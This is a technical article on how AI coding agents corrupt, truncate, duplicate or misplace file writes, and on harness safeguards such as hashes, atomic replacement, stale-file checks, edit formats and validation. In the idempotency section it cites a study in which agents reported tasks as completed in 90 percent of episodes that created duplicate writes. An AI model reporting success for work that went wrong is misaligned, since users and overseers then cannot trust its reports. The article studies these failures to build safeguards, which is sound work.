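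Most tasks have no exact limit, and for these a stricter threshold produces more false alarms. When damage is rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the false-alarm rate is small. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 edits and 10 of them lose content. A strict threshold catches 9 of these but also flags 5 percent of the correct edits, about 50 files. Only 9 of the 59 alarms, or 15 percent, are then real, and a person who has to check them all may soon stop checking carefully. A looser threshold that catches 7 and flags 0.5 percent of the correct edits produces about 12 alarms, of which 58 percent are real, but it misses two more losses.

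The coding agent Roo Code used to require the model to state how many lines its new file contained, and the harness warned the user if the content looked shorter than that, according to its *write_to_file* documentation. Using the predicted length had improved Roo Code's detection of incomplete writes, but language models often miscount. One of the three examples in the documentation gives 18 lines for a file of 19. In December, Roo Code (2025) removed the line count, partly to reduce errors from wrong counts.

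The check also wasn't independent, because the same model produced both the expected length and the content. A file size read from disk before the task doesn't come from the model.

Size checks may also become less useful as models improve. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models edit documents from 52 fields and then try to reverse their edits. It counted structured elements, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after each round trip, and treated any fall in the count as deletion and the rest of the damage as corruption. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest at the time mostly corrupted it. Corruption can change a file's size too, so a size check could still detect some of it, but much of it would look like failure D.

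### Files the agent had no reason to write

*Agent Read tool silently zeroes out files in external repositories*, a Cursor bug report, lists six files that were emptied when the agent read them. The files were in two neighbouring projects, although the user had configured the sandbox to limit writes to the main one. The user found out only when the application failed to compile or run. Checking only the files the agent meant to write would have missed the damage.

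Lo (2025), in *Tool expand_code_chunks mistakenly truncates file!*, reported that a viewing tool in Atlassian's agent Rovo Dev returned an error about a line number and emptied the file. A reply on Atlassian's forum called this a known bug in which the tool miscalculates the file's length and writes an empty file.

The listing should therefore cover every folder the agent can reach, including those it is only supposed to read. Cursor's staff suggested running `git status` in neighbouring projects after each session, which works for files that Git tracks, but many files at risk are not in any repository. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that recorded the location of the harm, 42 percent involved harm outside the project, including to system files and personal documents.

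A wide listing includes files that browsers, mail programs and system logs change all the time, which can make the real damage hard to spot. The user can leave out the folders that change most, but then nothing checks them. The listing also doesn't show what the agent read or sent elsewhere, and 17 percent of the harmful operations in the same study were leaks of secrets. It shows only the net result of a session, not which command caused a change.

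Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that deals with several of these problems by recording changes as they happen. It holds the agent's changes back until the user accepts them, and after each command it gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In 8, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the agent took the changes to be part of the job and left them for the user to judge.

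### When the tool reports failure but the write succeeded

Checking the disk also protects against assuming that a write failed when it succeeded. A command can reach its time limit just after saving the file, or a connection to a remote machine can drop before the reply arrives. The agent then gets an error and naturally tries again.

Repeating a write does no harm if the agent writes the same complete file both times. But if the agent was adding a row to the expense file, the second attempt adds it again, and the expense counts twice. A size check should therefore look for unexpected growth as well as shrinkage.

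In August 2026, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested a remedy in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. They ran an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite 300 times in a simulated business system with two tasks. One was to create and activate a customer record and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected faults at three levels. At the highest level, requests had a 35 percent chance of timing out after being sent, and other faults returned outdated data or applied only part of a change.

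In half the runs, the agent retried after an error without checking whether the change had already happened. In the other half, software around its tools checked first and retried only if the change had not happened.

| Task and fault level | Runs with a duplicate, immediate retry | Runs with a duplicate, check first |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% |
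| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the high fault level, checking first also raised the success rate on the customer task from 64 to 100 percent. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, and four of the six reductions in duplicates were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The first agent had explicit instructions not to check, so the experiment measures the harm from blind retries, not how much checking would improve an ordinary agent.

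It is less clear that retrying after the check helps. In a separate run on the customer task at the medium fault level, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded about 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one that checked and then retried, and 58 percent for one that retried blindly. But in the main experiment, checking and retrying had succeeded 100 percent of the time on the same task and fault level. Mansoor and colleagues attribute the difference to a different run configuration, so it is uncertain which of the two checking methods works better.

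The software also tested the invoice entry's amount and status, because an entry can exist without them. Similarly, a script that stopped halfway may leave an `expenses.csv` that has a new modification time but lacks its last rows. An agent that tests only whether the file exists would conclude that the job is done.

Agents don't always check without being told to. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), 310 episodes included an ambiguous reply, and agents called a designated checking tool before repeating an operation in only 60 of them. This count is rough because it relies on the names of the tools the agents used.

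When the instructions are clear, stronger models make far fewer duplicate writes than weaker ones. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes, most with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. When a write had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of episodes, compared with 18 percent for two weaker models.

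When the first request arrived late, the same careful models looked for its result, found nothing, and tried again, creating a duplicate in 56 percent of episodes. Across all the faults tested, agents reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the episodes that produced a duplicate.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request times out, and it either never ran or will run in ten minutes. For those ten minutes, every check gives the same result in both cases. To finish the job in the first case, the agent has to resend the request, but if it does so within the ten minutes, it creates a duplicate in the second. Waiting works only if the delay has a known limit. When requests always arrived after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the right result in 99 percent of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour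 gave the right result in only 84 percent.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns this into a rule. A retry is justified if the first attempt has definitely ended without any effect and can't take effect later, or if the service guarantees that a repeat will do nothing. Many online services offer that guarantee through an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request so that the service carries it out only once. When Li made such keys available for every write, duplicates from late requests fell from 61 to 9 percent.

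An ordinary file on a local disk has no such key, but the first condition is easier to meet because the harness can check whether the writing process is still running. Before rerunning a script that timed out, the harness should confirm that the script and any processes it started have ended, and only then compare the file with the listing from before the task.

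## Read-back, hashes and safe replacement of the old file

A file can keep its size while its contents change, as in failure D, where one digit is wrong. A program therefore has to read two versions to find out whether they are identical. If both are on the same machine, the `cmp` command compares them byte by byte and prints the position of the first difference. If keeping or sending a second copy is impractical, a program can compare hashes instead.

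A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and any change to them will very probably give a different one, according to the Secure Hash Standard from NIST, the US standards agency. If a damaged file's hash behaves like a random number, the chance that it matches the original's is 1 in 2^256, which is small enough to ignore.

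Deliberate forgery is also impractical, because a forger would need a second file with the same hash as the original. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives SHA-256's resistance to this as 256 − log₂(n) bits, where n is the file's length in 512-bit blocks. For the expense file, which has 1,500 blocks, forgery would take roughly 2^245 attempts. Replacing the stored hash would be far easier, so the hashes should be kept with the baseline, where the agent can't write. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reports that AI companies recently found flaws in widely used cryptography, but the only affected type it describes is public-key systems, which don't include SHA-256.

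On Linux, `sha256sum expenses.csv` prints the file's hash. The equivalent is `shasum -a 256` on a Mac and `Get-FileHash` in PowerShell. A hash mismatch doesn't show how much changed or where, so one wrong digit looks the same as 300 missing rows.

### Three comparisons

The harness first checks the file on disk against the payload. It hashes the bytes it is about to write, then reads the file back and hashes its contents. A mismatch means something went wrong between the harness and the file, such as a truncated write. The harness has to compute the first hash after any conversion of line endings or character encoding, or correct writes will raise false alarms. When a script changes the file, there is usually no payload to compare with, since the model sent only code.

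The second comparison, between the disk and the baseline, suits files that should have stayed the same. This command records a hash for every file in the user's home folder:

```
find /home/ana -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k2 > /var/audit/hashes-before.txt
```

After the expense task, a second list should differ from the first only in the line for `expenses.csv`. Comparing the lists gives stronger evidence than checking modification times, which programs can reset, but it is slower because the command has to read every byte. At 500 MB per second, reading 100 GB takes 200 seconds.

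The hash lists also help when an agent renames or moves files. The paths change but the contents shouldn't, so every hash in the first list should still appear in the second. In the bulk rename that left only one of 883 images, this test would have shown hundreds of missing hashes.

The third comparison comes before the write, when the harness checks the file's current hash against the hash from the agent's last read. If they differ, someone else has changed the file since then, and the agent is about to work from an old version.

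None of the five failures in the expense example involves a second writer, so the third comparison would pass them all. The other two give these results for `expenses.csv`, assuming that the losses in B, C and D arose in the model's output:

| Failure | Disk against payload | Disk against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A. No write | Caught if there was a payload | Caught, since the file should have changed |
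| B. Last 300 rows gone | Missed | Missed, since a correct edit also changes the hash |
| C. One row gone | Missed | Missed, for the same reason |
| D. One digit wrong | Missed | Missed, for the same reason |
| E. Wrong path | Caught only if the check reads the intended path | Caught, since the file should have changed |

In failure B, the model sent 900 rows and the disk holds the same 900, so the two hashes match. The first comparison would catch the loss only if the model had sent all 1,200 rows and the harness or file system had dropped 300 of them.

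### Where the check should start

A faithful write can still lose data, for a reason long known in network design. In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, considered how to move a file from computer A to computer B without damage. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network software, which splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, where software unpacks them and a second program writes the file to B's disk. Along the way, the disk may return wrong data, a program may copy the data incorrectly, the memory may fail momentarily, the network may lose packets, and either computer may crash partway through.

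Reinforcing each step of a file transfer would require every program involved to be correct, so Saltzer and his co-authors preferred a check at the end. The receiving computer reads the file back from its own disk, computes a checksum (a short value for detecting errors, like a hash) and sends the checksum to the sender. If it doesn't match the checksum of the original file, the transfer starts again. This check covers all the steps, and it is necessary however reliable the network is.

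"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a failure at M.I.T., where a checksum protected each packet as it travelled between gateways, the computers that linked the networks. Application programmers assumed that this made the network reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was stored inside a gateway. A faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. At that rate, a file as long as the expense file would have about a 9 percent chance of damage on each pass. Programmers repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through this gateway, and the owners of the corrupted files had to compare them by hand with old listings.

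Agyemang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used Resilient Write, a file-writing server, to write the paper that describes it. The server can build a long document from numbered chunks, checking the hash of each chunk as it saves it. Leftover chunks from an earlier attempt got mixed up with new ones, and the finished file had two preambles. The server also checks the hash of the finished file, but it compares that hash with the assembled text, which already contained the extra preamble, so the check couldn't catch the error.

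When an agent edits a file, the payload is also an intermediate copy. The read tool loads the data from the old expense file into the model's context, and the model then reproduces it in the payload. Comparing the disk with the payload checks only the final write. Most of the ways to lose a row, including a truncated read and a copying error, occur before that.

Saltzer and colleagues warn that the right end points depend on the application. In a live phone call, a damaged packet matters little because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence, but someone listening to a recorded message can't. The right check for a file written by an agent also depends on the task. When an agent composes a new file, there is no older document to lose, and comparing the file on disk with the payload covers most of what software can check without judging the content, but when the agent edits an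 existing file, the check has to start from that file.

An edit also differs from a transfer because the original and the new file shouldn't match. The corrected expense file should differ from the baseline in 12 places, so comparing their hashes can't show whether the edit is right. One solution is for the agent to list its 12 replacements, each with a row number, the old category and the new one. A separate program then applies them to a copy of the baseline, and the hash of the result should equal the hash of the file on disk. This catches B, C and D, because the expected file contains all 1,200 rows and all the original amounts. The agent may still have chosen a wrong category, but a person can review 12 replacements much more easily than 1,200 rows.

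Comparing the file on disk with the payload still helps locate the fault. If they differ, the harness can write the same payload again, which may well work. If they match but rows are missing, writing the payload again will produce the same loss, so the agent has to reread the source. Saltzer and colleagues likewise accept checks inside the network to reduce retries, provided that nobody relies on them for correctness.

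"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" also describes a weakness that applies to tools' success messages. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned a notice for every message it delivered, but these notices were never very helpful to applications because they didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the receiving application could confirm that.

### Replacing the old file in steps

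A careful replacement uses a temporary file and a rename, but it also flushes the data to disk and reads it back. A post in the Rust forum thread *How to write/replace files atomically?* quotes the core of this procedure, which in full has five steps:

1. **Write the new contents to a temporary file on the same file system.** If the program crashes or the disk fills up, the old file is still intact. The simplest way to stay on the same file system is to use the same folder.
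2. **Flush the temporary file to the disk.** This protects the new contents against a power cut.
3. **Read the temporary file back and compare its hash with that of the intended bytes.** If they differ, the program deletes the temporary file and the old one remains.
4. **Rename the temporary file over the old one.** Another program that opens the path gets either the complete old version or the complete new one.
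5. **Flush the folder.** This makes the rename itself survive a power cut.

The flushes matter because operating systems delay writing to disk. After a program writes and closes a file, the data may stay in memory for a few seconds (Norris, 2024, *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail*). The `fsync` call forces the transfer and waits for the device to report that it has finished. Without this call, the rename can reach the disk before the data, and a power cut at that point leaves an empty file under the right name. The documentation of a file-replacement package on pkg.go.dev warns of this result. The folder needs its own flush because flushing a file doesn't necessarily save its entry in the folder, according to the Linux manual's *fsync(2)*. Without the folder flush, the old version may reappear after a crash, even though the agent has already reported success.

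These steps provide two separate guarantees. A reader never sees a mixture of old and new contents (atomicity), and the new contents survive a crash (durability). A proposal for an atomic-write package in the Go language covers only atomicity, and notes that some existing implementations confuse the two.

A matching hash in step 3 proves that the operating system received the right bytes, but not that they are on the disk. The operating system keeps recently written data in memory, in the page cache, and normally answers reads from there. Other programs on the same machine normally read from the same cache (a code editor's internal cache is separate). The match is therefore enough to predict what those programs will see, but not what will remain after a power cut or what another computer will find on a USB drive unplugged too early.

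A read-back is least reliable after a failed flush. In *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, Rebello, Patel and colleagues found that all three Linux file systems they studied marked the affected pages in the cache as clean after a failed `fsync`. The operating system treats clean pages as already saved, so it does not try to write them again. A second `fsync` may then report success, and a read-back may show the new contents, even though the data never reached the disk. A harness should therefore treat a failed flush as a failed write and start again with a new temporary file. For stronger evidence, a program can bypass the page cache and read from the device, although the device may return data from its own cache.

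The rename can also replace a symbolic link instead of the real file, and the new file may have different permissions from the old one. The Rust library grex_core's *atomic.rs* avoids the link problem on Unix systems by finding and replacing the real file. According to the Go package's documentation, reliable atomic writes are impossible on Windows, but grex_core relies on a Windows function described in the library as atomic within one volume. A cautious user would keep a backup in either case.

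All five steps can succeed with the wrong contents. In failure B, a 900-row temporary file would pass the hash comparison and then completely and durably replace the 1,200-row original. But just before the rename, both versions are on the disk and the old one is still in place. A harness can then count the rows, run a format validator or compare the new version with the old, and refuse the rename if the result looks wrong. A bad version rejected at this point only has to be produced again, whereas undoing the damage after the rename requires a backup.

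### When someone else has changed the file

Suppose the agent reads the expense file at 10:00, a colleague adds row 1,201 at 10:05, and the agent saves its corrected 1,200 rows at 10:10. The colleague's row disappears. The write was atomic and the file on disk matches what the agent sent, so neither safeguard helps. *Write atomically*, a page in the documentation of the JavaScript framework Warlock.js, describes the same limit, where two atomic writes to one path both succeed and the later one replaces the earlier one.

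The third comparison prevents this. Resilient Write optionally accepts the hash that the old file should have. If the current hash is different, it rejects the write and returns a stale-file error. The agent can then read the file again and redo its edit on 1,201 rows.

This protection works only if the expected hash dates from when the agent read the contents. If the agent computes it at 10:09, just before writing, it gets the hash of the colleague's version, and the check passes even though the payload is based on the older version. It is safest for the harness to record the hash automatically when the agent reads the file.

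*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework for building agents that, like Fan and colleagues' harness, rejects an edit if the agent hasn't read the file or if the file has changed since the agent last read it. The agent gets an error message with an instruction to read the file. If the file has changed, the message also includes the times of the last read and the change. The read-first rule needs no special prompt.

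A read-before-edit rule prevents blind edits, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent saw the whole file. One of Roman and Roman's configuration examples cuts tool output to 5,000 characters, which would show about 62 of the 1,200 expense rows. If that counts as reading the file, the agent can satisfy the rule without seeing 95 percent of the rows. This matters more for a whole-file rewrite than for a targeted edit, which leaves the unseen rows alone. Roman and Roman describe the read-first rule only for the edit tool. For the tool that writes whole files, they mention automatic backups instead.

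The comparison also leaves a short gap. Resilient Write checks the old file's hash first, then writes, flushes and verifies the temporary file before renaming it. If a colleague saves a change during those steps, the rename overwrites it. Checking the hash again immediately before the rename would shorten the gap but not close it. Closing it requires every program that writes the file to use the same lock, and a spreadsheet program on a colleague's computer may not check the agent's lock.

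When software does report a stale file, agents seem to recover well, even those using weak models. Agyemang and colleagues tested 13 models on a task in which a file changed between two reads and the read tool returned an error. The model had to resume from its current position without starting over. Eleven models passed all three trials, including Llama 4 Maverick, which failed every other task in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 Pro failed all three, probably because of rate limits. The test involved reading, not writing, and each model had only three trials.

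### How far to trust Resilient Write

Agyemang and colleagues designed Resilient Write in response to the April 2026 session in which a filter silently dropped an agent's report. The server can scan a text for API keys and similar patterns before writing it. If it refuses a write, it returns a structured error with the likely cause, a suggested action and the number of retries left. It writes files using the first four steps above, from temporary file to rename, and logs each file's path, hash and size.

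In a replay of the session with the new server, the agent scanned the text first, found a key pattern, removed it and saved the report. The replay took two write attempts, compared with six in the original session. This shows that the design can handle the case it was built for, but it is a single replay. The file on disk matched the edited payload, not the text the agent had first tried to save. That was harmless here, but the hash comparison would also have passed if the removed pattern had been required content.

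The paper's most impressive numbers are not measurements. It compares a plain write, a write with a temporary file and rename, and Resilient Write:

| Measure | Plain write | Temporary file and rename | Resilient Write | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of data loss | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Estimate |
| Agent corrects itself | 5% | 15% | 65% | Estimate |
| Recovery time | 10 s | 5.5 s | 2 s | Measured during development |
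| Wasted calls | 25% | 12.5% | 3% | Measured during development |

To inform the estimates, Agyemang and colleagues asked a small local language model, Gemma 3, to rank how badly each kind of failure would affect an agent's productivity. Such a ranking can help decide which problem to fix first, but it doesn't measure how often files lose data. The paper's claims of a 50-fold reduction in data loss and a 13-fold improvement in self-correction rest on these estimates, so they shouldn't be used to predict results. The fivefold reduction in recovery time has better support, although the paper doesn't describe the test conditions.

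The individual safeguards have support that doesn't depend on those figures. One of the server's 186 automated tests changes a file without going through the server and confirms that the server then rejects a write with the old hash. File systems and databases have long used temporary files and renames.

The server replaces each file atomically but can't do the same for a group of files. If an agent updates both the expenses and a file of monthly totals, a crash between the two writes can leave new expenses beside old totals. The server also keeps its log inside the project folder, where an agent with shell access could change it. Because the log holds hashes and not contents, it could at best show that 300 rows had gone missing some time after a write, and the user would need the baseline to restore them.

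## Edits that land in the wrong place

A harness can write exactly what the agent sent and still damage the file by putting it in the wrong place. For a targeted edit, it has to work out from the agent's request which passage to replace. There are four common ways to specify that passage:

- In a search-and-replace edit, the agent quotes the old text and supplies the new text. The harness searches the file for the quote.
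- In a patch, the agent marks the lines to remove and add, with a few unchanged lines around them. The harness searches for those surrounding lines.
- In a line-range edit, the agent gives the numbers of the lines to replace.
- In a function edit, which works only for code, the agent names a function and supplies a new version of it.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses as of July 2026. In nine of them, the main edit tools search for quoted text or for the context in a patch. A tenth, Mini-SWE-Agent, has the model edit through shell commands, and the eleventh is not a code editor.

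### When the file shifts by one line

Suppose the agent reads these three rows of the expense file (shortened here) and has to move the dinner to Entertainment:

```
640  2026-03-02,Taxi,Travel,24.00
641  2026-03-02,Dinner,Travel,86.50
642  2026-03-03,Printer paper,Office,31.20
```

Before the edit arrives, a colleague adds a missing expense near the top of the file, and every later row moves down by one. The agent then asks the harness to replace line 641 with the corrected dinner row. Line 641 now holds the taxi, so the result is:

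```
641  2026-03-02,Dinner,Entertainment,86.50
642  2026-03-02,Dinner,Travel,86.50
643  2026-03-03,Printer paper,Office,31.20
```

The taxi entry is missing and the dinner entry counts twice, but no error appears. The file has the right number of rows, 1,201, and is only 2 bytes longer than it should be.

With a search-and-replace edit, the agent would have quoted the old dinner row, and the harness would have found it on line 642 and corrected it there. If the colleague had changed the dinner's amount instead, the quote would have matched nothing and the agent would have received an error, whereas a line-number edit would have silently restored the old amount.

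Checking whether the file has changed since the agent last read it would prevent misplaced edits caused by a colleague's changes. But the agent can cause the same error itself if it adds a row and then uses line numbers from before the addition. After each edit, Fan and colleagues' harness records the new contents as read, so the next edit needs no fresh read. That is safe with their tool, which matches quoted text byte for byte. With a tool that uses line numbers, the same rule would allow an edit based on an outdated number.

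### How often each format fails silently

Althoubi measured this with 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, he first built the correct final file, then expressed the change in each format and disturbed only the information that locates it. Some disturbances changed the indentation, and others added or removed lines above the target. Because the correct result existed before any edit ran, software could sort all 23,040 trials into successes, clean failures and silent failures.

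The study tested three kinds of search and replace. Exact matching requires identical characters, whitespace-insensitive matching ignores differences in whitespace, and fuzzy matching accepts a passage that is similar enough. It applied the patches with GNU patch, a standard Unix program, at two levels of tolerance for mismatched context. The clean-failure rates below are 100% minus the rates of the other two outcomes.

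| Format | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Clean failure, disturbed | Silent failure, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quote | 100% | 17.6% | 82.4% | 0% |
| Quote, ignoring whitespace | 100% | 57.1% | 42.9% | 0% |
| Fuzzy quote | 100% | 97.7% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Patch | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 46.4–62.5% | 0% |
| Line range | 100% | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Function name | 87.3% | 0% | – | 12.7%, even undisturbed |

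A one-line shift made line-range edits silently corrupt 99.1 percent of files. Function edits went wrong even in undisturbed files, because a file can contain several functions with the same name, such as a `load` method in each of two classes.

The success rates are less useful for ranking the formats, because each row combines only the disturbances that apply to that format. New indentation prevents an exact quote from matching, but a line shift alone leaves the quoted text unchanged. Exact matching should therefore succeed in ordinary use far more often than 17.6 percent of the time.

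### When a quote matches more than once

The zeros in the table also depend on the harness rejecting any quote that matches in more than one place. When Althoubi had it use the first match instead, silent failures rose from zero to 2.0 percent for exact matching and 2.3 percent for matching that ignores whitespace. In the expense file, `Dinner,Travel` might occur in dozens of rows, and the harness would edit the one nearest the top, whichever row the agent meant.

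The remedy is to lengthen the quote until it occurs only once in the file, which *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does by adding one line at a time in both directions. Two identical taxi rows can be told apart only by quoting a neighbouring row as well.

In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) tested search and replace on three collections of documents and programs with known correct results. Search and replace reproduced the correct file in 81 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the collection, and Liu attributes the failures to ambiguous quotes.

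Shell scripts usually lack this protection. The `sed` command reports success whether it replaced nothing, one row or fifty. An agent that edits by script can add the check itself, here in Python:

```
text = open("expenses.csv", newline="").read()
assert text.count(old) == 1
```

If the old text is missing or occurs more than once, the script stops before it writes anything.

### Fuzzy matching and refusing when unsure

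In Althoubi's study, fuzzy matching recovered most of the disturbed edits, but its silent failure rate was 2.3 percent. That rate rose to 39.3 percent when one request contained several edits, because each edit had less text to identify its location. Fuzzy matching never rejected an edit, so every wrong match damaged the file. Exact quotes, quotes matched without regard to whitespace, and patches still had no silent failures.

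Data files are probably even riskier, because their rows look alike. Two 80-character expense rows that differ in 4 characters are 95 percent similar. If the intended row has changed slightly, a neighbouring row may match better.

Some harnesses accept much weaker matches. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine methods in turn, starting with an exact match. Two of the later methods look for a block whose first and last lines match those of the quoted text, then accept it if the text in between is similar enough, with thresholds of only 0.3 and 0.5. Such a tool could overwrite a colleague's changes to the middle of a block without warning. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI also tries a fuzzy match and, if that fails, asks a language model to repair the edit.

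Althoubi's alternative, Robust-Apply, refuses an edit unless it can establish the location:

1. It rejects a quote that is too short to identify a place.
2. It looks for an exact match, then for one that ignores whitespace, and applies the edit if the match is unique.
3. Otherwise, it scores the two most similar passages. It applies the edit to the better one only if that passage scores at least 0.90 and leads the other by at least 0.20.
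4. In all other cases, it returns an error.

The required lead matters most for the expense file, where a wrong row could easily score above 0.90. Several other rows could too, so the tool would not select any of them.

Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, or 0.01 percent. It occurred when GNU patch applied a patch at a shifted location despite mismatched context. The silent error rate stayed at or below 0.05 percent when the two thresholds were changed moderately, so the result doesn't depend on exact settings.

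Robust-Apply prevents some silent errors, but it also refuses many edits, all of them valid. On disturbed single edits, it applied 51 percent correctly, compared with 98 percent for fuzzy matching. In 1,000 such edits, it would refuse about 470 that fuzzy matching gets right and prevent about 23 silent errors, or roughly 20 extra refusals for each error prevented. It refused none of the undisturbed edits that used quotes or patches, so the number of refusals in practice depends on how often files change between the read and the edit.

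After a refused edit, an agent usually needs only one more read and another attempt, but it can get stuck. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) searched 4,000 runs of two coding agents for failed edits and found one in which the agent tried to replace text in the same file 183 times, until it reached its spending limit. Barbaste and colleagues report that another harness, Hermes, rewrites the whole file after three failed edits. For the expense file, that would risk losing rows, whereas the failed edits are harmless. It would be safer to have the agent reread the relevant rows and build a new quote from them.

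Fuzzy matching makes sense when a reliable later check will catch a misplaced edit. Without one, it is better to refuse the edit, and the simplest way to do that is to require an exact match. Between April and July 2026, Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, switched to requiring exact, unique matches. Barbaste and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger models need less tolerance, but they also note that Vibe's old tool used fuzzy matching only to suggest corrections in error messages. The switch is therefore weak evidence that fuzzy edits had become unnecessary.

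### Limits of the study

Althoubi simulated the disturbances, so the 99.1 percent is the chance of damage once a file has shifted. If one in a hundred line-number edits were applied to a shifted file, about 1 percent of all line-number edits would go wrong. Althoubi doesn't estimate how often edits are applied to shifted files. Only nine edits in the study were written by a real model, and all nine were valid.

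The files were all Python, and the tests ran on one Linux computer. Another 55 edits, to the Python library `requests`, gave similar results, with silent failure rates of 2.5 percent for fuzzy quotes and 100 percent for line ranges. The difference between quotes and line numbers should hold for other kinds of text because it follows from how each format works, but the exact rates may differ.

The study also didn't test whether the intended change was right. An agent can accurately quote the wrong passage. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) gave models review comments on R programs, each with a line number and a quotation of the line. In some runs, the number and quotation pointed to the wrong line, although the comment still described the right change. The models tended to follow the misplaced pointer, and their correctness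 fell sharply. The harness accepted only exact, unique matches, which can't protect against an agent that has chosen the wrong target.

### Formats and models

Line numbers are unreliable even when nobody else touches the file, because models often get them wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on several formats and averaged its scores on five sets of coding tasks. The model solved 33 percent of tasks when software located its patches by line number alone, 38 percent when the model saw numbered lines, and 54 percent when software located much the same patches by their surrounding text. When Liu randomly moved the line numbers in correct edits by at most one, only 15 percent of the results were still exactly right.

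The choice between quotes and patches depends more on the model. In *Diff-XYZ*, Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025) had models write 1,000 real code changes in different formats. GPT-4.1 reproduced the new file exactly in 95 percent of cases with search and replace and 81 percent with standard patches. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano did so in 7 percent of cases with search and replace and 50 percent with patches. Training may also matter. Willison (2026) relays a theory that recent Anthropic models misuse other harnesses' edit tools because their training favoured the one in Claude Code. Developers of a harness that supports several models may therefore need to test its edit tool with each of them.

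A newer format keeps line numbers but adds a check of the content. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), the read tool labels each line with its number and a tag of two or three characters computed from its text. The agent refers to a line by both, and the harness rejects the edit if the line at that number no longer matches the tag. The programmer antirez describes a similar scheme with four-character tags, which saves the agent from repeating long passages it wants to delete.

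In the shifted expense file, line 641 would contain the taxi entry but the agent would send the dinner entry's tag, so the harness would almost certainly reject the edit. With a tag of two hexadecimal digits, as in _can1357's examples, a different line would have the same tag about one time in 256. Identical lines always share a tag, so text meant to follow a line containing only a closing bracket could still be inserted after the wrong bracket.

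_can1357 tested 16 models on 180 small repairs to JavaScript code, with three runs per task. The tags did at least as well as search and replace for most models, and patches did worst for nearly all. Grok Code Fast 1 gained the most, rising from 6.7 percent with patches to 68.3 percent with tags. The post doesn't separate edits that failed with an error from edits that landed in the wrong place, so it is better evidence that the format is easy to use than that it is safe.

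The evidence for editing by name has the same gap. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents select a function by its name and, if needed, its class, as in `User.load`. With GPT-5, this reduced failed edits to 0.10 per task, from 0.85 with a text-based tool. Adding the class should prevent many of the name collisions that Althoubi found. But Kim and colleagues counted error messages in the agents' logs, and an edit that silently replaced the wrong function would not have produced one.

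## Parsing and structural validation

An edit in the right place can still leave a file that no program can read, for example by omitting a quotation mark. Structural validation tests whether a file obeys the rules of its format. It needs no baseline, so it also works on new files. But without a baseline, it can't detect missing content unless the loss breaks a rule.

### Five levels

Suppose each row of the expense file has an ID, a date, a description, a category and an amount, and that a refund also gives the ID of the original expense. A program can convert each row to a JSON object and check it against a schema, a list of required fields, types and allowed values. In the widely used JSON Schema language, it could look like this:

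```
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["id", "date", "item", "category", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "id": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "item": {"type": "string", "minLength": 1},
    "category": {"enum": ["Travel", "Entertainment", "Office", "Gifts"]},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": -500, "maximum": 500},
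    "refund_of": {"type": "integer"}
  }
}
```

The schema is the third of five levels, each of which assumes that the file has passed the ones before it:

| Level | What a pass shows | A failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decoding | The bytes are valid text in the expected encoding | A script saves "Café" in the older Latin-1 encoding, and the byte for "é" is not valid UTF-8 |
| 2. Parsing | The text follows the grammar of the format | `Dinner, client` has no quotation marks, so its comma creates an extra field |
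| 3. Schema | Required fields are present, with allowed types and values | An amount reads `86.5O`, with a letter O |
| 4. References | Everything the file refers to exists | Row 903 refunds expense 412, which is not in the file |
| 5. Use | The program that needs the file accepts it | The accounting program no longer has a category called Gifts |

A file can pass parsing and structural validation and still contain errors. If a program reads UTF-8 text as Latin-1 and saves the result as UTF-8, "Café" becomes "CafÃ©", which decodes without an error. Many JSON Schema validators ignore the `format` keyword unless the user turns it on, so they would accept 31 February as a date.

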